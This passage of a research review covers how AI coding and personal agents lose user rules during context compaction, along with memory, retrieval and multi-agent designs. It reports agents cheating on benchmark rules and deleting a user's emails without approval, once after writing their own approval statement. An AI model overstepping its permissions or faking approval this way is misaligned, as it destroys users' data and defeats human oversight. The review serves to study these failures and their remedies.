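These counts include rules that were already missing from an earlier summary. They are probably slightly too low, because the model seems to have missed some lost rules. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels, and in 16 of the 21 disagreements only the model had marked the rule as present.

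Part of the rise in omissions over a run may come from a change in which models wrote the summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted the most rules, and it probably wrote a growing share of the later summaries because it compacted its history most often.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, avoided this problem by tracking the same constraints through several summaries. They placed 20 project constraints, such as a client's veto on the database software Redis, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns, mentioning each only once. 91% of the constraints survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If every round had preserved 91% of what was left, 75% would have survived all three. The later rounds had to compress the conversation more, which may explain the faster loss. Zahn and Chana propose their own memory system as an alternative, so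 they have an interest in showing that summaries work badly.

### Instructions in real coding sessions

Benchmark tasks usually state their rules once, but real users add and change instructions as they go. Salle and colleagues therefore took 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Language models did the labelling in three steps:

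1. Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversation before the compaction and listed the user's constraints that still applied, with an exact quotation for each. This produced 269 constraints.
2. It then compared each constraint with the next summary, without seeing the conversation. A constraint counted as preserved if an agent with only the summary would still know to follow it.
3. It sorted the constraints into categories, such as features to build or instructions about how to work.

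The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints overall. They lost only 6.2% of feature requirements, but 35.9% of process instructions (such as pausing for review between phases) and 36.8% of scope limits (such as not changing a certain file). The sample contained only 39 process instructions, so the true rate for that category could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 52%, though even 23% is well above the rate for features.

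A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the total loss at 24.5%. The two judges agreed on 89% of the constraints, and in 22 cases GPT-5.6 Sol marked as dropped a constraint that Claude Sonnet 5 had marked as preserved. Like Claude Sonnet 5, it found more loss among process instructions and limits on scope than among features, so the pattern doesn't depend on which model did the labelling.

Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and that they can often continue without a rule, though not correctly. An agent that loses a feature requirement can also often work it out from the code it has already written, but code rarely shows that the user wanted a review before the next phase. The instructions lost are therefore mostly those that the agent cannot recover from files on disk.

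The study checked each constraint against only one summary. Sessions with several compactions could lose more, unless users notice and repeat themselves.

### Why another study found much larger losses

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on average only 17% of users' side constraints survived summarisation. A side constraint is an instruction that limits how an agent works without changing its goal, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". The researchers wrote 15 of these and inserted them into long histories of chats, work with tools, and web research.

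Their average covers eight compaction methods, including two that do not write summaries and kept almost none of the constraints. One of these keeps only the last five turns, so it inevitably loses a rule from the first message. The other deletes words that a small model considers unimportant. Averaging the published results for the other six methods shows that they kept about 9% of constraints with open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters and 50% with GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model. The study tested no leading model, whereas Salle and colleagues ran their benchmark on much stronger models.

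The set-up was also harder than most real sessions. The researchers put each constraint in the first message and often joined unrelated tasks to reach 100,000 tokens. The average chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so a model summarising it had little reason to think that a request for metric units in the first conversation still applied. The summaries were also very short, averaging about 1/182 of the original length.

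A constraint's position strongly affected whether it survived summarisation. When gpt-oss-120b summarised histories of work with tools, it kept 36% of constraints from the first message and 80% of those from the last, so the instructions that start a job were more likely to be lost. Repeating a constraint helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints already present in real software issues, together with the coding runs that resolved those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, so the use of artificial constraints doesn't fully explain the low scores. But losing these constraints often made no difference to behaviour, because many of them required something a model would probably do anyway. Given a choice between two actions, a model with only the compacted history picked the one that obeyed the constraint 80% to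 86% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers restated the constraint.

### Whether lost rules lead to violations

Salle and colleagues initially conclude that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first summary, so lost rules could not have started it. Their count of when each run first broke a rule supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before the first summary | After a summary that dropped the rule | After a summary that kept it | Unclear |
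|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 typically broke a rule within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps, while all its instructions were still in context. The GPT models usually broke a rule after a summary had omitted it. This timing is weak evidence that the omission caused the violation, because their summaries omitted most of the rules nearly every time. Breaking a rule could also cause its omission, since an agent that is already breaking it may have little reason to include it in a summary.

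A better comparison is between rules a summary kept and rules it dropped. Excluding runs in which the agent had cheated before the first summary, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both datasets, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

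Experiments that deliberately remove a rule give much clearer evidence. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then some unrelated work, and then a request that the rule prohibited. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but broke it 30% of the time after one compaction. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 but zero for GLM-5.1.

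Chen then edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke a rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when the rule was added to the same summary. GLM-5.1 also broke rules 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% when working from its own. It therefore did well in the main test because it wrote better summaries.

The effect of compaction also depended on the type of rule. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow the safety rules without instruction because their training already discourages breaking them.

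These experiments show that losing a rule can cause an agent to break it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Each test ended with a direct request for the prohibited action, while most of a ProgramBench run probably gave the agent no particular reason to cheat. The summaries were also very short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke 28%.

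Wang and colleagues tested a more natural situation, based on a February 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly began deleting a Meta researcher's emails after compaction. Their agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, had to go through 460 emails and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". They made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of the 100 continuations the agent deleted emails without approval.

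In 28 of those 30 cases, the summary had dropped the instruction. By this count, agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summary lacked the instruction and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it. The second group comes from only five summaries, so the exact rates are uncertain. The experiment also used only one model, which is much weaker than today's best.

### Remedies

Asking more explicitly for constraints helps only partly. Wang and colleagues extended a general compaction prompt with a request to preserve every constraint, including its conditions and details. On the chat histories, this raised the share of constraints kept from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

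A harness can copy the original instructions word for word into every new context instead of summarising them. Chen and colleagues did this in CompAct-Bench, so their scores do not measure any harm from losing those instructions. Copying takes few tokens when the instructions are short, but summarisation can still drop rules that the user adds later.

Chen tested a version that stores each rule separately and reinserts it after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% to zero across the seven models, using about 47 tokens per rule. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

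The remedy worked less well in the inbox experiment. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced continuations with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and began deleting at the same time.

Restating rules may work better than keeping the full history. In Wang and colleagues' two-choice tests, gpt-oss-120b obeyed the inserted constraints 59% to 71% of the time with the full history, and at least 93% of the time with a compacted history followed by the constraint. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that some older models obeyed prohibitions less as a conversation grew, even with the rules still in context, and that restating the rules restored compliance.

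The harness has to identify a user's rules before it can restate them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints. However, they prompted the model to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task, so it might leave out a request to avoid one folder during one repair. The list also only grows, so a harness would need a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn.

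Users can also write the rules in a file themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and reloads the copy in the project's main folder after compaction. Rules for particular folders or file types enter the context when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarises them along with everything else. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must persist to the main folder's CLAUDE.md.

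An agent may not follow the file even when it is in context. Anthropic describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration", recommends fewer than 200 lines, and warns that agents follow longer files less reliably. Anthropic publishes no figures on how often agents break the file's rules after compaction.

For rules that must never fail, Anthropic recommends permission settings or hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs before an action and can use to block it. The agent in the inbox experiment could delete emails without any such check. If the harness had required the user's approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, whatever the summary contained. Such checks work only for rules that software can test. A program can block changes to a folder, but it could not easily check whether an agent has followed an instruction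 to prefer simple solutions.

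## Experiments with notes, retrieval and other memory outside the window

A rule in a CLAUDE.md file survives compaction because the file is outside the context window. Agents can protect their own findings the same way by writing notes, searching an archive of old text or keeping a database of facts. This external memory can serve one long job or carry over to later ones. In experiments, it helped agents that kept accurate notes and read them at the right time, but agents that trusted outdated notes sometimes did worse than agents with no memory.

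An early system of this kind, MemGPT (2023), copied the way an operating system moves data between a computer's working memory and its disk. The model kept its instructions, some key facts and the latest messages in its context, and called functions to move other text to storage and back. GPT-4's standard window was about 8,000 tokens at the time. The largest windows are now more than a hundred times that size, and many agents store text in ordinary files, but the basic arrangement is the same.

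### Progress files

The simplest design is a file where the agent records what it has done and what remains. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that uses such files to build web applications over many sessions, each starting with an empty context.

Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough. Given only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Claude Opus 4.5 tended to fail in one of two ways. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to infer what had happened. Other times, in a new session later in the project, it found that much of the application existed and declared the job finished.

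The harness hands the work over as follows:

1. **Set-up.** The first session has its own prompt. It writes a start-up script, a progress log and a list of features, and saves them in Git, software that records every version of a project's files.
2. **Feature list.** The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 entries. Each describes a feature, gives the steps for testing it and records whether it works. All of them start out marked as failing.
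3. **Catching up.** Each later session finds the project folder, then reads the progress log and the Git history.
4. **Work.** The agent builds one feature at a time.
5. **Hand-over.** Before the session ends, the agent updates the log and leaves the code documented and free of major bugs.

If its entries are accurate, the list makes an agent starting a new session less likely to mistake a half-built application for a finished one. But if an agent marks a broken feature as working, agents in later sessions have little reason to test it again. According to AI Engineer (2026), which runs developer conferences, Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. An agent can still damage a list stored this way.

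Anthropic reports that the harness worked for its engineers, but this account is not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much the files contributed.

Starting a fresh session with a hand-over file is an alternative to compaction, and which works better depends on the model. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work too early as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Compaction did not fix this "context anxiety", but starting a fresh session did. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later described the fresh sessions as "dead weight" for that model. The newer harness still kept its plans in files.

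Anthropic's hosted service for agents also saves a complete log of each session outside the window. The agent can fetch any stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

### Retrieval by similarity

A log of a million tokens is too long to reread at every step. Retrieval systems select a few passages from it instead:

1. Software splits the old text into passages, such as single chat messages.
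2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the software compares q with the vector p of every passage.
4. The harness adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's context.

A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

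similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Retrieving five passages of 300 tokens each adds only 1,500 tokens to the context, even if the archive contains 1.5 million.

The retrieval score measures whether a passage is about the right subject, but not whether it is still true. Suppose a user said in March that the team releases software from the branch "main", and in June that it had switched to "stable". Both messages closely match the question of which branch to use, so retrieval can return the outdated one. Retrieval also works badly when an answer depends on the whole archive, as in Fang and colleagues' puzzle logs.

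### Records that software can update or retire

Structured memory stores separate facts instead of passages. In *LEDGER* (2026), for example, a language model extracts candidate facts from conversations and later matches each question to the stored facts. Storing facts separately makes it possible to replace one when it changes.

Memory systems differ in how they handle a new fact that contradicts a stored one. An append-only memory keeps both facts, while a last-write-wins memory replaces the old one. *StaleBench* (2026) compares several more elaborate systems. Mem0 and LangMem decide what to do with each new fact as it arrives, while Graphiti, which stores facts as links in a network, marks a contradicted link as invalid. The ERASE method retrieves the five stored facts closest to a new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each of them.

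Editing memories can destroy good information. When *StaleBench* tested its own version of ERASE, only 1.3% of answers were outdated, but the model had also deleted facts about unrelated subjects. The search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts. A larger model can also keep worse records than a small one. With one memory library, a model answered 83.3% of questions correctly when a small model had maintained the memories, but only 61.3% when the larger GLM-4.6 had maintained them.

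A safer option is to retire old records without deleting them. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give each record a key, such as "preferred language", and a value, such as "Python". Their software counts the observations that support the record (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the record's reliability as:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system retires a record when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when the record's recent success rate falls below 0.34. The second rule matters for well-established records, because after 10 confirmations it would take 25 contradictions to bring the estimate below 0.3. If a record has three recent outcomes, two failures are enough to retire it under the second rule. Retired records go to an archive that ordinary searches ignore, and the system can restore them if the facts change back.

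This requires software that can tell when two observations concern the same thing. That is easy for a preferred language but harder for a note such as "the client seems nervous about the launch".

### What memory benchmarks measure

LongMemEval (2024), a widely used benchmark, tests how well models answer questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. According to *Context as an Environment* (2026), one version has about 50 past sessions per question, or 115,000 tokens, and another has about 500 sessions, or 1.5 million tokens. A third version, called Oracle, includes only the sessions that contain the evidence. A newer test, BEAM, extends the history to 10 million tokens.

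MemoryAgentBench (2025) supplies information in instalments, and some later facts contradict earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues tested several kinds of memory on 300 questions of this type, with about 6,000 tokens of facts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering. With append-only memory, 58.3% of answers were correct. Last-write-wins memory, which simply replaces old values, reached 89.0%, the same as Zhou and colleagues' own system.

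The system did much worse on harder versions, each tested with 20 to 100 questions. It scored 68.0% with 32,000 tokens of facts and 0% with 262,000. On questions that required connecting several facts, it scored 4.0% even at the shortest length. The system found facts by matching words, so better retrieval might have prevented some of these failures.

Language models can rely on outdated facts even when retrieval is perfect. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the relevant sessions from LongMemEval, and the model still answered 36 of 306 questions wrongly. Two language-model judges agreed that it had used an outdated fact in 16 of the 36. These 16 included 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combined several sessions, but only 2 of the 8 failures on questions about a single updated fact. Human reviewers tended to blame outdated facts less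 often than the judges did, so the true share may be lower.

### Why recall says little about later work

A question about past chats specifies what the agent should look for. An agent asked which database the client rejected may correctly answer Redis, but then choose Redis a week later while setting up a cache, because nothing in that task prompts it to check the client's preferences.

Even an agent that knows about a change may not act on it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid, found that models could recognise that the old memory was outdated yet fail to apply the new information. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old information still held.

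An agent's work also depends on lessons that nobody stated in a conversation. After spending an hour on a failed repair, an agent has to work out why the repair failed, judge whether the cause will come up again and write down something useful. Recall tests don't include any of these steps.

Recall tests can also miss faults in the memory itself. *LEDGER* points out that neither LongMemEval nor LoCoMo, another chat benchmark, checks whether the evidence given to the model is current and trustworthy, or whether the user had asked the agent to forget it. *LEDGER* checks all three, but like the other two benchmarks, it does not test whether memory helps the agent with a later task.

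### Tests of improvement on later tasks

The best evidence comes from comparing the same agent with and without memory on a series of tasks. Anthropic did this with Slay the Spire, a card game that players start from scratch each time. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that memory files improved the model's performance three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's, and that Fable 5 reached the game's final act three times as often.

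The result suggests that newer models make better use of notes. But Anthropic didn't publish the scores or the number of games, and a threefold difference could mean gains of 2 and 6 points or of 10 and 30. A stronger player might also benefit more from the same notes, so Fable 5 didn't necessarily write better ones.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers a wider range of tests, and 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports the results. In one task from the benchmark CL-Bench, Claude answered questions by querying a database. After each answer, it saw the correct one and could write a note. Every question started a new session, and only the notes carried over.

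Models differed in how they used their notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with unverified guesses about its mistakes and read its notes first on fewer than half of the questions. An instruction to read them first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Claude Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without such an instruction. Most of Claude Opus 5's notes contained a rule, the evidence for it and warnings about pitfalls.

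When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having a memory. The experiment shows that notes can improve later answers, but all the questions concerned one database and the notes included earlier answers, so it does not show that the models would do better on a different kind of work.

Anthropic also compared the notes of two models after about 10,000 steps of the game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Many of its notes described situations that soon changed, and it spent more and more time managing its files. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 had nine files, mostly plans and tested strategies, and had won four badges. It left out facts that the screen always shows, such as the player's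 position. Fable 5 is a much better model in general, so the comparison does not show how much its notes helped.

Independent evidence is more mixed. On LOCA-bench, letting agents keep notes in files had inconclusive effects, and those notes were used only within a single task.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) measures improvement across tasks more strictly. Agents build up memories over ten rounds of training tasks in simulated households, online shops and science labs. After each round, they attempt a separate set of tasks that never add to the memory, so they can't score well by storing the answers. According to the study, agents can reproduce errors from their memories. Its remedy, anti-persistence, keeps records of past attempts but writes new, temporary guidance from them for each task, so a wrong conclusion does not become permanent.

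### When memory is worse than none

Conor Bronsdon gives an everyday example of an outdated note in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026). Two weeks after Bronsdon gave an agent a persistent memory, the agent reported that a supplier's approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had granted it a week earlier.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much damage such records can do. In their main experiment, a simulated agent repeatedly chose between tools and stored what had worked. Partway through, the correct choices reversed without warning. A second version used real files, and a third used changing user preferences. The table shows the share of successful tasks after the full reversal:

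| Memory | Tool choice | Tool choice with real files | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% | 83.7% |
| Append-only | 21.0% | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| Last-write-wins | 21.0% | 20.3% | – |
| Records that the system can retire | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Last-write-wins failed in the tool tests because it stored only successes, so an outdated choice stayed in memory until the agent happened to succeed with a different one. The same method did well on MemoryAgentBench, where the agent received new facts directly.

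Zhou and colleagues had fixed programs make the choices to isolate the effect of the memory, so these figures do not measure how a language model would behave. A language model might have stopped trusting a record after several failures. The reversal was also an extreme case, and append-only memory did well while the stored facts were still correct. On user preferences, however, even the best system did no better over the whole experiment than one with no memory.

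Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated record, η the chance that it then follows the record, and b the benefit of the records that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if:

ξ × η > b

For example, if an agent retrieves an outdated record in 40% of tasks and follows it half the time, the correct records have to raise its success rate by more than 20 percentage points to compensate.

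A similar effect occurs with real models. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that navigate using images and a partly outdated record of their surroundings. In the main setting, GPT-4o reached its goal in 14.4% of runs when it used the record and 28.8% without memory. It entered a deadly location in 74.4% of runs with the record and 28.0% without. The problem was not specific to GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Having no memory was also competitive or safer for the Claude and Qwen models in the study.

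Checking each entry before use made all four models safer than trusting the record. Removing every outdated entry raised success in the harder settings by 18 to 24 percentage points.

### How false notes persist

A false note can keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct the note. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that an online service failed. An agent that reads the note avoids the service and never learns that it is working again. The paper proposes storing several possible explanations with their probabilities, so the agent still has a reason to test the alternatives.

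Correcting a fact in an agent's memory may leave behind conclusions that the agent drew from the old version. Suppose an agent learns that a client has moved from London to Tokyo, but its notes still say to schedule calls for the London afternoon. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when only the original fact was corrected, and 99.6% when the outdated conclusion was also removed. Replacing the outdated conclusion with an unrelated one of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the outdated conclusion's content. The longer a mistake stayed in memory, the more conclusions the agent built on it.

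Agents can also record things that were never true. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after long conversations. When the agents stored a note about a proposal the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed in 86% to 100% of cases. Hermes kept the old value after 27% to 47% of changes. OpenJarvis kept the limits on a proposal, such as its applying to only one project, in 4% to 11% of cases. Moving information out of the context window therefore does not by itself protect a user's restrictions, because the agent may lose them when it writes the note.

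Claude made a similar mistake in Pokémon Red. According to 机器之心, it used a building near a mountain pass as a landmark but wrongly noted that the building was on the far side. It concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, then fell down a one-way slope back to the earlier road. It did this three times and never reached the next city.

### Reviewing the notes between sessions

Anthropic then had Claude review the folder that contained the false note. In this process, which developers call dreaming, a model compares its notes with the original logs between sessions and rewrites them. Claude found the error, continued from the corrected notes, crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is a single case, but it shows why keeping the full log is useful even if the agent rarely reads it during a job. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a related safeguard,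 a record of which session wrote each note and an option to restore earlier versions.

Dreaming can also organise information. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 spend 128 sessions building a wiki, a set of linked summary pages, from about 350,000 company files containing 420 million tokens. On 25 questions about the files, agents with both the wiki and a search tool met 61% of the grading criteria, compared with 53% for search alone and 48% for the wiki alone. With so few questions, chance could account for the 8-point gain over search. The combination also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each building session used a million tokens, it would take 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as the building used.

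The wiki helped more when answers drew on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several documents, agents scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search. The wiki brought no clear gain on another task, where search could usually find each answer in a single file. In one case, Claude turned 10 documents into a 68-page wiki that was 1.77 times as long as the originals.

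A harness can load the most important notes at the start of every session, so the agent does not have to search for them. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file that serves as an index to the other notes. A mistake in the loaded part would appear in every session.

### Recursive language models

The methods so far store notes or passages and bring some of them back into the context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, instead keep the whole input outside the window and let the model examine it with code:

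1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only a description, such as the input's length and first few lines.
2. The model writes code to search the text, split it or count things in it.
3. The code can also call a language model on any part of the text. A short loop can start thousands of these sub-calls and save their answers in other variables.
4. The harness adds only a short excerpt of the printed output to the model's history.
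5. The model repeats this until it has put its final answer in a variable. The answer can therefore be longer than the model could write in one go.

The recursion depth is the number of levels of calls. At depth 0 the model can only write code, at depth 1 it can also call other language models, and at greater depths the called models can run code and make their own calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on tasks that need different amounts of the input. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a program's files. In their version of BrowseComp-Plus, the answer lies in a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling and counting nearly all the entries in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly all possible pairs of entries. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The table shows the scores with GPT-5, out of 100:

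| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
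| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Salle and colleagues' example of compaction failing is the compaction agent's score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. But GPT-5 alone also scored 0.1, with an input that filled only about an eighth of its 272,000-token window, so the low score is little evidence of what summaries lose. More likely, GPT-5 could not make so many comparisons by reading the list. A program can have a model label each entry once and then compare every pair itself.

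The setup of the BrowseComp-Plus comparison also favours the recursive method. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the compaction agent's summaries, while the recursive method used GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls. The recursive method still cost more per question at depth 1, at $0.99 compared with $0.57 for the compaction agent.

An ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive method on BrowseComp-Plus when its input was in a file. Access to the original text and a way to search it seem to be enough for finding a few facts in a large collection. Sub-calls mattered more when the answer depended on most of the input.

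The benefit also depends on how well the model writes code. With Qwen3-Coder, the recursive method scored only 23.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at depth 1 and 21.1 at depth 3, partly because the model made many syntax errors. In a separate test of long reasoning problems, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. Hints on how to divide the problems raised the two scores to 65.6 and 32.0.

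In these tests, the whole input was available from the start and did not change. An agent on a long job has to deal with a history that grows as it works and includes old entries that later events make false. The main model's own context also fills up, though slowly. If each turn added 2,000 tokens, GPT-5 would run out of space after about 136 turns, however much text its code had processed.

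## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

Handing parts of a job to sub-agents keeps each agent's context short, but the agents share only messages, which may leave out something another agent needs. A single agent has the whole history, but must find what it needs in it as it grows. Experiments can show which disadvantage hurts performance more on a given task, provided both setups get the same resources.

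### Why computation has to be equal

A group usually makes many more model calls than a single agent, and extra calls can improve results even if the agents never communicate. Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. They may beat one agent that answers once because they shared their answers, but also because five attempts give more chances of a right answer and revising lets each agent work on the question for longer.

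A fairer baseline than a single attempt is to have one model answer the question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports results from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which debate beat a single attempt on average, but not a majority vote. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right an average of 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' answers before the debate 74.7%.

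Five votes are also much cheaper than the debate, since debating agents read as well as write. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes. In *PACE*'s experiment, five agents debated for three rounds, making 15 calls. Including the text the agents read, the debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers.

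That experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 250 exam-style questions. Debate scored 56.7%, while voting over separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens, a difference easily explained by chance. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with ones about unrelated questions, debate still scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages contributed little. Debate also led all five agents to the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

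*PACE* also re-examines nine published studies, five of which compared groups of agents with both a single attempt and repeated attempts by one agent. In those five studies, groups beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than repeated attempts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so the count does not measure how often groups help in general.

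The agents in these debates usually saw the same question and evidence, so they could not give each other new facts. Groups have more to gain if their members read different material, make different kinds of mistakes, or can check answers with an outside tool. Sub-agents on a real job often read different material, so tests with tools and documents are more relevant.

### Five ways to organise the work

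Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison of this kind. The researchers, from Google and MIT, later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised group, a planner divides the task and checks what the workers return.
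- In a decentralised group, the agents discuss the task directly until they agree.
- A hybrid group has a planner, but its workers can also message one another.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025. All arrangements had the same tools and the same limit on total iterations, so each agent in a group got fewer iterations than an agent working alone.

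The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change with two of the group arrangements:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web search) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
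| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

These percentages are changes relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised groups did best on web search (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, the groups did about as well as single agents (−0.3%).

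The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one worker could read regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third assess the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other. The planner then combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in sequence and covered less.

In PlanCraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The discussion used up budget the group needed for crafting.

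Kim and colleagues report that all arrangements used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A centralised group averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent 7.2, so the group had far fewer reasoning tokens for each turn. Comparing arrangements at equal token use is a fair way to measure efficiency, but it may overstate a group's disadvantage when the user is willing to pay for more computation.

### The 45% threshold

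Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict scores from the task, the language model and the arrangement. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression falls to zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%. The model predicts that extra agents will help if the single agent scores below that and do harm if it scores above.

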